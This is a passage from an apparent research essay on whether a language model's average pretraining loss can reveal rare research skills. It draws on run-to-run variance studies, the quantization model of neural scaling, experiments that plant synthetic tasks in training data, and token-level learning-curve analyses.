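A standard deviation of 0.001 nats is too low for small models. Ajroldi and colleagues trained their 50-million-parameter model five times and found a standard deviation of 0.00267 nats after removing the sampling error, and up to three times as much with higher learning rates or smaller batches. At 0.00267, the number of runs required rises from 1,800 to nearly 13,000. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. Varying only the starting parameters gave 0.0076 and varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072, so either one produced nearly as much variation as both together.

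*Straight to Zero* (2025) calls the variation between five runs of a 111-million-parameter model "remarkably low", except for some runs at the highest learning rate, where training became unstable. Variation that is small enough for choosing a learning rate could still be much larger than 0.0001 nats.

Larger models' losses seem to vary less between runs. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, used low-precision arithmetic to train two models three times each on a trillion tokens. The highest and lowest validation losses differed by 0.064% for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 0.04% for one with about 30 billion. If the losses were around 2 nats, those gaps are 0.0013 and 0.0008 nats. The range of three results is on average about 1.7 standard deviations, so σ would be roughly 0.0005 to 0.0008, and the experiment would take between 400 and 1,000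 runs of each kind. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but 0.001 looks like the right order of magnitude.

The calculation also assumes that the runs scatter without extreme outliers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small models and found that training was mostly very consistent, but with some outliers. A few such runs could shift a mean by far more than 0.0001 nats.

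Giving both methods the same random seeds, which fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, can make a small difference in loss easier to detect. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), changing either seed moved the training loss of a 124-million-parameter model by more than 0.01 nats on average. Runs that shared both seeds and had closely matched learning rates stayed within about 0.002 to 0.003 nats of each other. Prime Intellect, an AI company that tested AI agents on a training speedrun, notes that the loss still changes when the same recipe is repeated with the same seed, because the processors aren't deterministic, but by much less than it does with a new seed.

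Using the same seed for both runs helps less as the methods being compared become less alike. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a new model design with a standard one at 191 million parameters, using the same seed for both in each comparison. The new design's loss was lower by 0.0047 nats with one seed, higher by 0.0011 with another, and lower by 0.0064 with a third. Adding physics papers would change the data, so the two runs would see different text from some point on even with the same seed.

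Scaling curves are far too imprecise to detect the contribution by training one large model and checking whether its loss is lower than predicted, although this would take less compute. Dey and colleagues regarded their curve as accurate because their largest model finished within 0.5% of the predicted loss. For that model, 0.5% is 0.008 nats, or eighty times the contribution in question.

### Attribution

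Even if someone used enough text and enough runs to establish a fall of 0.0001 nats in average loss, they still couldn't tell which tokens had caused it, as with "helium" and "gas". One token in 10,000 might have improved by 1 nat, every token by 0.0001 nats, or a common word that makes up 1% of the text by 0.01 nats.

Contributions can also cancel. If research-relevant tokens are 1 in 10,000 of the total and their loss falls by 1 nat, while loss on all other tokens rises by a little over 0.0001 nats, the average rises slightly even though the model gets much better at science. This could easily happen if a developer replaced a small part of the web text in the training data with papers and measured loss on web text.

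Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, found something similar on a larger scale. They tried out changes to the design of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, keeping the training data the same, and compared average loss with accuracy on twelve standard tests. Three of the designs that did worse make the point:

| Change to the model | Rise in validation loss | Fall in average accuracy |
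|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.4% | 16 points |
| SSMax | 3.0% | 6 points |
| AttnRes | 13% | 6 points |

Sigmoid Attention had the smallest rise in loss and by far the largest fall in accuracy. SSMax and AttnRes had the same fall in accuracy, though their losses were very different, so nobody could have inferred the accuracy figures from the losses. Perhaps Sigmoid Attention and SSMax did badly on a small set of tokens that the tests depend on, whereas AttnRes did somewhat worse on everything. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues didn't break the loss down by token. They also limit their conclusion to changes in how a model's attention mechanism produces its output.

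### Labelling the tokens

Most of these problems come from averaging over tokens that nobody is interested in. Suppose instead that experts read some papers, mark the research-relevant tokens, and compare the two models on those alone. Let the mean improvement be 1 nat again, and let the differences have a standard deviation of 2 nats, which is four times the earlier value because these tokens are harder and more varied. The same formula gives

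n = (3 × 2 / 1)² = 36 tokens

in place of 225 million. Taking one token from each of 36 unrelated papers would also keep the observations close to independent. If the standard deviation were 4 nats, it would take 144.

Run-to-run variation matters much less here too. It differs by type of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), an older study of translation models, found that the standard deviation across four seeds averaged 0.0021 nats on patents and 0.0057 on Wikipedia text. The mean over a few dozen difficult tokens would vary more. But even if it varied by 0.3 nats, over a hundred times the figure that Ajroldi and colleagues found for average loss, two runs of each kind would be enough to detect an improvement of 1 nat.

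Any improvement is also easier to attribute, because it must be on the marked tokens. It could still come from recall if the better model was trained on the papers, so the papers should be newer than both models' training data.

The labels don't have to be perfect. If three-quarters of the marked tokens were ordinary ones that didn't improve at all, the mean improvement would drop to 0.25 nats and the comparison would need 576 tokens, assuming the same standard deviation. Having the experts choose the tokens without seeing either model's losses is more important. Someone who picked the tokens on which the second model had improved most would find an improvement even between two equally good models.

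Researchers could instead test ability directly, but ordinary benchmarks are also quite noisy. When Agrusa and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model three times, the validation losses agreed to within 0.064%, while the scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, differed by almost 10%. Labelled tokens might give a steadier measurement, but most existing labels are too coarse. *Essential-Web v1.0*, for instance, rates depth of reasoning only for whole documents.

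## Rare skills in theory and in experiments that plant them in training data

The calculations so far assume an improvement on research-relevant tokens and estimate its effect on the average loss. They don't show when in training the improvement would come, or whether a model would ever learn a skill that helps predict so few tokens. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that covers both questions. The theory resembles Millidge's list of features ranked by how much they reduce loss, but it is mathematical enough to give numerical estimates.

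### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues suppose that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta after the packets of energy in physics. A quantum could be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers. They make three assumptions:

1. A model either has learned a quantum or hasn't, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
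3. The frequencies at which quanta help with prediction follow a power law.

Number the quanta in order, starting with the one that helps most often. In the simplest version of the theory, each token depends on at most one quantum, and quantum k helps with a share

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

of all tokens. The exponent α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall off. ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. With α = 0.34, for example, quantum 10 helps about 1/22 as often as quantum 1, and quantum 100 about 1/480 as often.

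Suppose also that learning any quantum saves the same g nats on every token that depends on it. A model that has learned the first n quanta still loses g nats on each token that depends on a later one, so its reducible loss is

g Σ p_k (over all k > n) ≈ g n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

Approximating the sum with the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity gives n^−α/α, so reducible loss falls as a power of the number of quanta learned. The curve looks smooth but consists of a huge number of small steps.

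To turn this into a scaling law, one has to convert n into model size or amount of data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^−α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some threshold number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. A training set of D tokens contains about D p_k examples of quantum k, so the model learns it once

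D p_k = τ

Since p_k shrinks as k^−(α+1), the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues derived this for models trained on the same data many times. They get the same exponent for a single pass by assuming that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The theory predicts the exponent for data from the exponent for model size, which allows a rough check. The Chinchilla formula has an exponent of 0.34 for model size, so the exponent for data should be 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. The fitted value was 0.28. Michaud and colleagues also looked at exponents from several other studies, but found them too messy to confirm or refute the theory.

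The assumption that every quantum saves the same amount isn't essential. The loss on a rare token may fall further, because a model that knows only how often each token occurs gives it a very low probability. If the saving on quantum k is −ln p_k, the loss curve has a logarithmic correction but remains close to a power law.

### One rare skill and all the others

If a skill helps with one token in a billion and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it, the threshold condition gives D = 1,000 / 10⁻⁹, or a trillion tokens, which is within reach of recent models. If the skill saves 1 nat on each token that needs it, learning it lowers the average loss by a billionth of a nat. With the larger saving of −ln p_k, which here is 21 nats, the average falls by 0.00000002 nats, still tens of thousands of times smaller than run-to-run variation.

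The theory therefore allows for a skill that a model certainly learns but that nobody could ever find in the average loss. It also gives a point in training at which the skill should arrive, which Gwern's argument lacked, but calculating that point requires knowing the skill's frequency and threshold. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast future abilities by estimating how often each would help with prediction, but there seems to be no such estimate for research ability.

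The picture changes when we consider all the unlearned skills together. The next skill in line contributes about g n^−(α+1)/ζ(α+1), and everything still unlearned contributes g n^−α/(α ζ(α+1)). Dividing the second expression by the first leaves

n / α

The saving g cancels out. For the one-in-a-billion skill, the result depends on the exponent. The two rows below use exponents of 0.34, the Chinchilla value, and 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia, a family of small open models. Both rows assume a saving of 1 nat.

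| α | The skill's rank | Weight of the unlearned skills, as a multiple of this one | Their total contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 2 million | 6 million | 0.006 |
| 0.083 | 20 million | 240 million | 0.24 |

The totals differ by a factor of 40, so the theory doesn't determine how much loss remains in the tail of rare skills. But both are far larger than any one skill's contribution. If the developer trains on ten times as much data, the model with α = 0.34 learns about 9 million more skills, and its average loss falls by 0.0026 nats. With α = 0.083, it falls by 0.038 nats. A few repeated runs would be enough to detect even the smaller drop.

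In this theory, average loss shows how far down the list of skills the model has got. If we knew that a certain research skill was number 5 million, we could tell from the loss roughly when the model had learned it, even though learning that skill barely changes the loss. Similarly, shoe size indicates how well schoolchildren read, although learning to read doesn't affect their shoe size.

But like Millidge's list, the counter works only for one mix of training data. Suppose a developer adds text in which the one-in-a-billion skill is useful, so that it helps with one token in a million. The model then learns the skill after a billion tokens instead of a trillion. On an unchanged validation set, the skill still lowers average loss by a billionth of a nat. Two models could therefore have the same average loss to eight decimal places even though only one has the skill.

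### Multitask sparse parity

To check that the mechanism can work at all, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with the assumed structure. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is a 1, and its position identifies which of 500 tasks to do. The other 100 bits are random. Each task uses its own three positions among those 100, such as 12, 40 and 93, and the answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The network has to learn the positions from examples.

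This is about as discrete as a skill can get. Someone who knew two of the three positions would still do no better than a coin toss, because the third bit flips the answer half the time. The loss is 0.69 nats for guessing and falls to zero once the task is known.

The tasks occur with power-law frequencies, with α = 0.4. From that, one can work out how far each would lower the average loss:

| Task | Share of inputs | Fall in average loss once learned (nats) |
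|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.055% | 0.0004 |
| 500 | 0.006% | 0.00004 |

Michaud and colleagues varied the width of a network with one hidden layer from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Average loss fell roughly as a power law with width, data and training time. But the loss on any single task stayed flat for a while and then dropped quite suddenly, mostly earlier for common tasks.

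So the planted skills did move the overall loss, as they had to, because the dataset contains nothing else. Learning task 1 takes away about a third of the initial loss, while task 500 would be invisible on the curve. The rare tasks still count as a group. When a network has learned the first 100, the other 400 make up 6.5% of the inputs, about 120 times the share of task 101. (The n/α rule gives 250, but it assumes a list that never ends.)

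A task's learning time rose as the 0.81 power of its rarity (the inverse of its frequency), whereas the theory predicts that it rises in direct proportion. As a result, a task 100 times rarer took about 42 times as long to learn, and average loss fell faster over training than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. If the same held for language models, they would learn very rare skills somewhat earlier than the threshold condition implies.

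None of this shows that language consists of quanta. Michaud and colleagues looked for them in the smallest Pythia model, using 10,000 tokens that it predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. They grouped tokens that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training, assuming that such tokens rely on the same part of the network. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which each token was the next number in a numbered sequence.

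According to the theory, the sizes of these groups should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. When they tried the method on the parity dataset, whose true exponent was known to be −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The measured −1.24 is therefore compatible with the theory, but also with many alternatives. The method was also applied only to tokens that a very small model predicts well, which are poor evidence about rare skills.

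### A planted task in ordinary text

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested how a rare skill competes with the other text in a language model's training data. They planted artificial tasks in the pretraining data of OLMo, an open family of language models, and trained five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a large public text collection.

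The researchers took 100 unrelated tokens from the vocabulary and gave each one a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, an example is three tokens long, such as "address analyze pony". Here "pony" means that the number of "address" is lower than that of "analyze", and "provisional" would mean that it isn't. In the modular addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. Half went into the training text and half into a test, so a model that only memorised its training examples would fail the test.

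The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch (the text the model processes between parameter updates) to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones. On modular addition, only the larger models given frequent examples went from memorising to learning the general rule.

Huang and colleagues also followed two tasks that occur naturally in the text: adding small numbers, and continuing phrases like "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number. Models learned these tasks and the planted comparison task in order of frequency, as the quantization model predicts.

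The paper doesn't report how much the planted task changed the average loss, but the task's frequency limits how large the change could be. In the comparison runs, a batch contained 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. When a model goes from guessing between the two labels to always getting them right, its loss falls by 0.69 nats on one token per example.

| Examples per batch | One example per | Fall in average training loss (nats) |
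|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,000 tokens | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 420,000 tokens | 0.000002 |
| 1 | 4.2 million tokens | 0.0000002 |

A model could reduce its loss a little more by learning that one of the two labels comes next, but none of these changes would be visible on a loss curve.

Huang and colleagues also measured average loss on C4, a collection of cleaned-up web pages. C4 doesn't contain the planted task, so the task contributes nothing to that average. But when they plotted task loss against C4 loss, models of all sizes followed nearly the same path at 10 to 100 examples per batch. In that range, one could estimate how well a model compared the secret numbers from its C4 loss, without knowing its size.

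This is the clearest case so far in which average loss indicates how well a model has learned a skill, even though the skill contributes nothing to that average. The two losses probably fall together because both reflect how much the model has learned from the same training run.

The pattern did not hold at one example per batch. Larger models had a lower task loss than smaller ones with the same C4 loss, and the smaller models' task losses levelled off one after another. If research skills are that rare, a small model trained for longer might match a larger model's average loss but still lack some of the larger model's rarer abilities.

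Frequency matters as well as size. A model trained on 100 examples of the comparison task per batch learns it much sooner than one trained on a single example per batch, but their losses on web pages should hardly differ. Inferring the skill from average loss therefore requires knowing how much relevant material was in the training data. Huang and colleagues knew the amount because they had added the material themselves, but it would be very hard to determine for research skills.

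### Forgetting between examples

The threshold condition in the quantization model depends only on how many examples a model has seen. Huang and colleagues tested whether the spacing between examples also matters. They kept the overall frequency of the comparison task the same but gave the model one example in every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. The task loss was almost the same with small gaps but higher with larger ones.

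Their explanation is that a model partly learns the task from each group of examples, and then updates from ordinary text undo some of the learning before the next group arrives. They give a minimal example with a single neuron and two tasks, one common and one rare. Let θ be the angle by which the neuron has turned from the common task towards the rare one. When θ is small, each update on the common task shrinks it by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. After G such updates,

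θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G θ₀

With η = 0.01, 82% of the angle is left after 10 updates and 13% after 100. Adding a second neuron solves the problem because each task can then have its own neuron.

Larger language models seem to benefit in the same way. In the OLMo runs with 100 examples every 100 batches, Huang and colleagues examined the neurons most involved in the task. They compared the direction of change that would improve performance on the task with the direction that came from training on ordinary text. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and varied a lot from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged almost exactly zero, so ordinary text was much less likely to disturb what that model had learned about the task.

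A simpler experiment suggests that more data can't always make up for a network being too small. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, in which the network predicts numbers from other numbers. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, meaning the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. Such a network leaves out a rare task if the task's best feature has lower utility than the least useful common feature the network keeps. When they trained for a million steps instead of 100,000, the tasks the networks had left out still didn't improve.

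A small model might therefore never learn the one-in-a-billion skill. A trillion tokens would contain 1,000 examples of it, but they would be a billion tokens apart on average, with hundreds of batches of other text in between. The model might forget most of one example before it reached the next, and more text of the same kind wouldn't help.

The rarest planted task was still about 24 times as common as that skill, and Huang and colleagues caution that results may differ at extreme frequencies. They also didn't test models larger than 4 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that a large model's advantage on rare material is greater than its average loss indicates, and insights of any one kind are probably very rare in scientific text.

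### Arithmetic of increasing length

The parity tasks differ in frequency but are equally hard. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, mainly study how prediction of single tokens in real text improves, but they also ran an experiment in which the skills differ in difficulty. Its synthetic task, Mano, consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, so 20 + 5 makes 2. Expressions range in length from 1 to 10, and longer ones take more intermediate steps. The model has to give the result as a single token, without writing out those steps.

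Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on 51.2 million of these expressions in two runs. In the first, all ten lengths were equally common. In the second, frequency fell with the square of the length, so expressions of length 10 were 100 times rarer than those of length 1.

When all lengths were equally frequent, the model still learned them strictly in order, from 1 to 10, so difficulty alone was enough to make it learn the skills in sequence. The average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following the power law seen in language models. This fits the idea that the shape of the curve depends on how many skills a model learns at each stage.

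Only the answer token counted towards the loss, so the planted task again accounted for all of it. Guessing among 23 answers gives a loss of 3.14 nats. In the equal mix, mastering expressions of length 10 would lower the average loss by a tenth of that, or 0.31 nats, which would be easy to see on the loss curve. In the skewed mix, the same ability would lower it by 0.02 nats. If Wang and colleagues had placed the expressions in web text at one per million tokens, the reduction in the equal mix would have been 0.0000003 nats instead of 0.31.

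The two runs learned the test expressions in a fairly similar order. Among 5,955 expressions that both models learned during the measurement period, the correlation between the two orders was 0.87. This is weak evidence that difficulty matters more than frequency, because the hard expressions in the skewed mix were also the rare ones, so both factors would favor a similar order. A mix in which the longest expressions were the most common would have been a better test.

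Another part of the experiment bears more directly on average loss. Wang and colleagues resumed training from three points in the run, with random wrong answers in 5% of the new training examples. When they chose examples the original model had not learned by the end of its training, validation loss over the next 10,000 steps was almost the same as with correct answers. When they chose examples of the kind the model had learned early, it forgot some of what it knew, and the loss went up.

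During those 10,000 steps, nobody could have told from the average loss whether the examples of the hardest skill were correct or nonsense. The difference would presumably have appeared in the loss later, once the model could learn from them. But a developer who judged advanced scientific text by its short-term effect on average loss could easily discard it as useless.

### Is research ability a quantum?

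Research ability must differ in some way from the quanta in the simple version of Michaud and colleagues' theory. The middle estimate in the previous section was that 1 token in 50,000 is research-relevant, so a model would see 1,000 of them in its first 50 million tokens. If research ability were a single quantum of that kind, the model should have learned to do research by then. But a language model trained on that much web text can barely write a coherent paragraph.

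A skill that a model learns late needn't be extremely rare, because it could just be hard to learn. Michaud and colleagues give every quantum the same threshold number of examples, which Mano suggests is unrealistic. If research took 20 million examples to learn instead of 1,000, a model would learn it at about a trillion tokens, the same point at which it learned the one-in-a-billion skill. Research would then contribute 0.00002 nats, 20,000 times as much as the rarer skill. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in their regression experiments, where a model could learn a common task after a rarer one if the common task was more complex.

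A research-relevant token might also depend on many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that most tokens in real text don't seem to depend on a single quantum, because their loss falls at several model sizes. They propose that several quanta each reduce the loss on such a token slightly, and call these tokens polygenic, after traits like height that depend on many genes. An ability would then improve gradually if the quanta it needs are spread out along the list, and suddenly if they are close together.

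In their own theoretical sketch, Wang and colleagues make the stricter assumption that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned every regularity it depends on. The difference would matter for forecasting. A step in a proof might take three skills, which a model learns at 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion training tokens. If each skill helps separately, the loss on that step falls three times, and the first two falls give some warning. If the model needs all three, the loss stays flat until a trillion tokens. Real research steps are probably somewhere in between, since knowing the field narrows down the possible next words even for someone who can't follow the argument.

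Skills may also build on each other. Michaud and colleagues treat the quanta as independent but say a hierarchy, where some depend on others, could make more sense. In a hierarchy, the frequency of an advanced skill would matter little until the model had learned the skills it depends on. The Mano runs fit this quite well. Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to examples from one stage of the learning order at a time. This helped most when that stage was close to the one the model had reached. Moving 10 percentage points of the training mix to such examples let the model reach its target 2.3 times as fast when training resumed from a quarter of the way through, and 5.6 times as fast from three-quarters. Examples far ahead of the model's level did little or nothing.

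Models may also not learn in discrete units, or quanta, at all. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply. An apparently sudden drop in loss on one token could even be noise, which they couldn't rule out without training several models of each size. If learning is smooth, average loss could still indicate progress on rare material, as long as a model improves on rare and common material together.

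Of these possibilities, research ability seems most like a combination of many skills that build on each other. Reading a graph or noticing a contradiction helps with everyday text, as addition does in Gwern's example. If that is right, many of the skills used in research are high on the list, and average loss should track a model's progress through the list reasonably well, at least for models trained on similar data.

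Average loss can't establish whether the model can combine those skills. Suppose two skills each help with 1 token in 10,000, and text needs both together on 1 token in 100 million. With a threshold of 1,000 examples, a model learns each skill after 10 million tokens. If it has to learn the combination as a separate quantum, that takes 100 billion tokens. For a discovery that nobody has made yet, the training text contains no examples of the combination. The threshold then can't be met, however large D is, and a model could make the discovery only by combining skills it had learned from other text.

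## Which tokens improve during pretraining, and in what order

Nobody knows in advance which skills a token in ordinary text requires, so researchers look at how its loss changes during training. They save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and measure each copy's loss on the same tokens. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) did this in *RHO-1* before designing a method for training on selected tokens only. They trained TinyLlama, a general-purpose model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens from web pages about mathematics. After every billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint and tested it on about 320,000 validation tokens.

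Lin and colleagues fitted a straight line to each token's losses to measure the overall change. They called a token "high to low" if the line fell by more than 0.2 nats and "low to high" if it rose by more than 0.2 nats. They sorted the remaining tokens by whether the final loss was above or below the average.

| Loss over the 15 billion tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Fell | 26% |
| Stayed low | 51% |
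| Stayed high | 11% |
| Rose | 12% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens became noticeably easier for the model to predict, and roughly half as many became harder. These changes partly cancel out in the average loss.

The category names are a bit loose. A token whose loss falls from 5.0 to 4.7 counts as "high to low", although the model still gives it a probability below 1%. We also can't learn much about insights from the categories. If 1 in 500 validation tokens was decisive, all of those roughly 640 tokens could have been among the 12% that got worse, and the table would look the same.

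Lin and colleagues also looked at tokens whose loss kept fluctuating. Most came from messy text, such as gibberish, timetables, lists of references and custom symbols. Some were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks. The loss on a proof step too hard for a model of this size would probably also have stayed high, so we couldn't distinguish it from gibberish by loss alone.

A token's loss may rise during pretraining and later fall. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) identified tokens that a 1.3-billion-parameter model predicted worse and worse after the first tenth of its training. Larger models also got worse at these tokens for a while, but then improved. The paper's analysis found nothing in the surrounding text that set these tokens apart.

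In the same study, models of different sizes largely followed the same token trajectories when these were plotted against validation perplexity instead of training time. A small model and a large one with the same average loss therefore seem to make similar predictions. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with their planted comparison task at moderate frequencies, but it did not hold at one example per batch. The overlap for broad groups of tokens may likewise hide differences on very rare ones.

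### One main drop per token

Wang and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, with their Mano experiment as a controlled check. It included more than 110 training runs on real text, using models with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The longest run trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of Chinese and English text that included books, papers, mathematics, reasoning and code.

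The loss on a typical token stayed high for a while, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training, and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues described this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here t is the training step and ℓ_after is the value at which the token's loss settles. Δ is the size of the drop in loss, and λ sets how sharp the drop is. τ is the learning time, the step at which half of the drop has happened.

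Suppose the loss on "helium" starts at 5 nats and settles at 3, with a learning time of 40,000 steps and λ = 0.001. Then Δ is 2, and the loss falls to 4.8 at about step 37,800, 4.0 at step 40,000 and 3.2 at about step 42,200. It barely changes between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, loss on the same tokens dropped at about the same time. Chang, Tu and Bergen had already found this on a smaller scale in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023). They followed a million tokens through five runs, and many had sudden rises or falls in loss that were surprisingly consistent between runs. When a token is learned therefore seems to depend mostly on the token, its context and the training data, and less on the random seed.

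The sigmoid allows only one main change in loss per token, which may be too simple. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at a certain model size, while the loss on others declined gradually across all sizes. A wide sigmoid can approximate a gradual decline. But if the loss on a token falls at several separate points, as it might when predicting it takes several skills, the fit assigns it a single learning time and misses the early drops that could signal later ones.

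### How the drops add up to a smooth curve

Wang and colleagues considered three explanations for why the average loss falls smoothly if every token's loss has one sudden drop. The smoothness might come from the training procedure, each token's loss might itself follow a power law, or different tokens' losses might drop at different times. The similar timing across random seeds counts against the first explanation, and the S-shaped curves count against the second.

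To test the third, they worked with the rate at which the average loss falls. A single token adds to this rate only around its own learning time, as a brief pulse whose total area is Δ. If all tokens have roughly the same pulse g, then

rate of fall at step t ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ

where p(τ) is the density of learning times, which gives the share of tokens the model learns around each step. For example, if 1% of tokens have learning times between steps 50,000 and 60,000 and each drops by 0.8 nats, the average loss falls by about 0.008 nats over that stretch.

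The number of tokens the model was learning fell over the course of training, roughly as a power law. Wang and colleagues gave every token the same average pulse, placed the pulses at the measured learning times, and got a curve close to the real one. The match was also close when they replaced training steps with amount of data (50 runs) or model size (60 runs). It held too for a very small model of a different design, tested with two tokenizers and three data mixtures, where the reconstruction had an R² between 0.955 and 0.988 (1 would be a perfect match).

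Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because if the sigmoids fit the individual tokens well, their average has to fit the average loss. The more informative result is that replacing each token's own pulse with a shared one made little difference. So the shape of the loss curve depends mainly on how many tokens the model is learning at each point in training, and hardly at all on how each token's loss drops.

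Wang and colleagues also sketch why learning times might follow a power law. Suppose that the regularities in language form levels, from spelling at the bottom to long arguments at the top. Each level has *a* times as many regularities as the one below, and each of them occurs 1/*q* as often. The number of regularities with frequency f is then proportional to

f^−α, with α = ln a / ln q

With a = 3 and q = 4, α is 0.79, so a tenfold drop in frequency comes with about six times as many regularities. If rarer regularities take longer to learn, learning times will have a long tail. Nobody has measured *a* or *q* for real text, so this explanation is only plausible, but it predicts much the same pattern of learning as the quantization model.

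The slope of the loss curve doesn't solve the attribution problem with "helium" and "gas" either, because it depends on how many tokens have falling loss and how far that loss falls, not on which tokens they are.

### The order of learning

Wang and colleagues averaged the learning times within each domain, meaning each broad category of text. For most domains they also reported the median size of the drop:

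| Domain | Average learning time | Median drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and papers | early | not reported |
| General web text | early | 0.815 |
| Mathematics | middle | 0.803 |
| Knowledge, English | middle | 0.792 |
| Knowledge, Chinese | middle | 0.829 |
| Reasoning | late | 0.806 |
| Questions and answers, English | late | 0.796 |
| Code | latest | 0.855 |

The model learns tokens from different domains at different times, but their loss falls by nearly the same amount. The median drop for reasoning text is within about 1% of that for general web text, so a typical reasoning token lowers the average loss about as much as a typical web token, but later in pretraining.

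The earlier estimates of the contribution assumed an improvement of 1 nat. The measured medians of about 0.8 nats suggest that this was reasonable. However, the medians cover all the tokens in a domain, nearly all of which are ordinary, and the loss on a decisive token could drop by much more.

Scientific papers are among the first texts a model learns, well before code, because they are mostly academic prose, which is quite repetitive. For example, a model can learn that "statistically" often precedes "significant" without understanding either word.

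The average learning time for papers has the same weakness as average loss. Suppose 499 of the 500 tokens in a paper have a learning time of 10,000 steps, and the one decisive token has a learning time of 100,000. The average is 10,180 steps, less than 2% later than if the decisive token had the same learning time as the rest. A domain can therefore have an early average learning time even if the model learns every insight in it very late.

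The loss on some tokens never drops during a run, so these tokens have no learning time to measure. Wang and colleagues call them unlearned. Their longest run ended at 300 billion tokens, so a skill that takes a trillion tokens to learn, like the one-in-a-billion skill considered earlier, would not appear in the order. If the averages leave out unlearned tokens, a domain full of steps that were too hard for the model could appear to be learned earlier than it is. This might affect papers more than most domains, since they contain reasoning that a model with 1.5 billion parameters surely can't follow.

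Two other patterns are more useful because they concern properties of single tokens. The first is that models learned rare tokens later than common ones. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern, and also found that models are less likely to forget frequent tokens.

Part of the reason may be how embeddings are trained. A language model stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. *TIDE* (2026) calculates that a very rare token's embedding receives a training signal orders of magnitude weaker than the embedding of a token that occurs a million times as often.

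But an insight doesn't have to contain rare tokens. In the competition solution about n³ + 100, the decisive step was "−10", a minus sign and a common number. The finding of a medical trial may depend on whether the next word is "higher" or "lower".

The second pattern, the amount of context a token needs, is probably a better guide. For each token, Wang and colleagues found the shortest stretch of preceding text with which the model could predict it 90% as well as with all the preceding text. The more context a token needed, the later the model learned it, and this trend held through the group that needed the most context (more than 256 tokens).

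Predicting the key result of a paper typically requires the methods, the data and the argument so far, which can run to thousands of tokens. The top group includes such results along with anything else that needs more than about a page of context, such as the name of a character from the previous chapter. Still, the pattern suggests that models learn most research-relevant tokens late, even though they learn papers early.

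*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) recorded when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, reached a fixed accuracy on a set of simple tasks. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. They mostly learned tasks that combine several others after learning the component tasks. If research combines many skills, this also suggests that models would learn it late. However, the study measured accuracy on tasks, not loss on tokens, and its tasks were far simpler than research.

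### Frequent words

Average loss can also fall while loss on rare words rises. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Kim (2025) trained models that differed only in tokenizer vocabulary size, from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. Even the smallest vocabulary had a single token for nearly every common word, so the larger ones mostly added rare tokens. To make the vocabularies comparable, Kim measured loss per word, adding up the losses on the pieces when a tokenizer had split a word.

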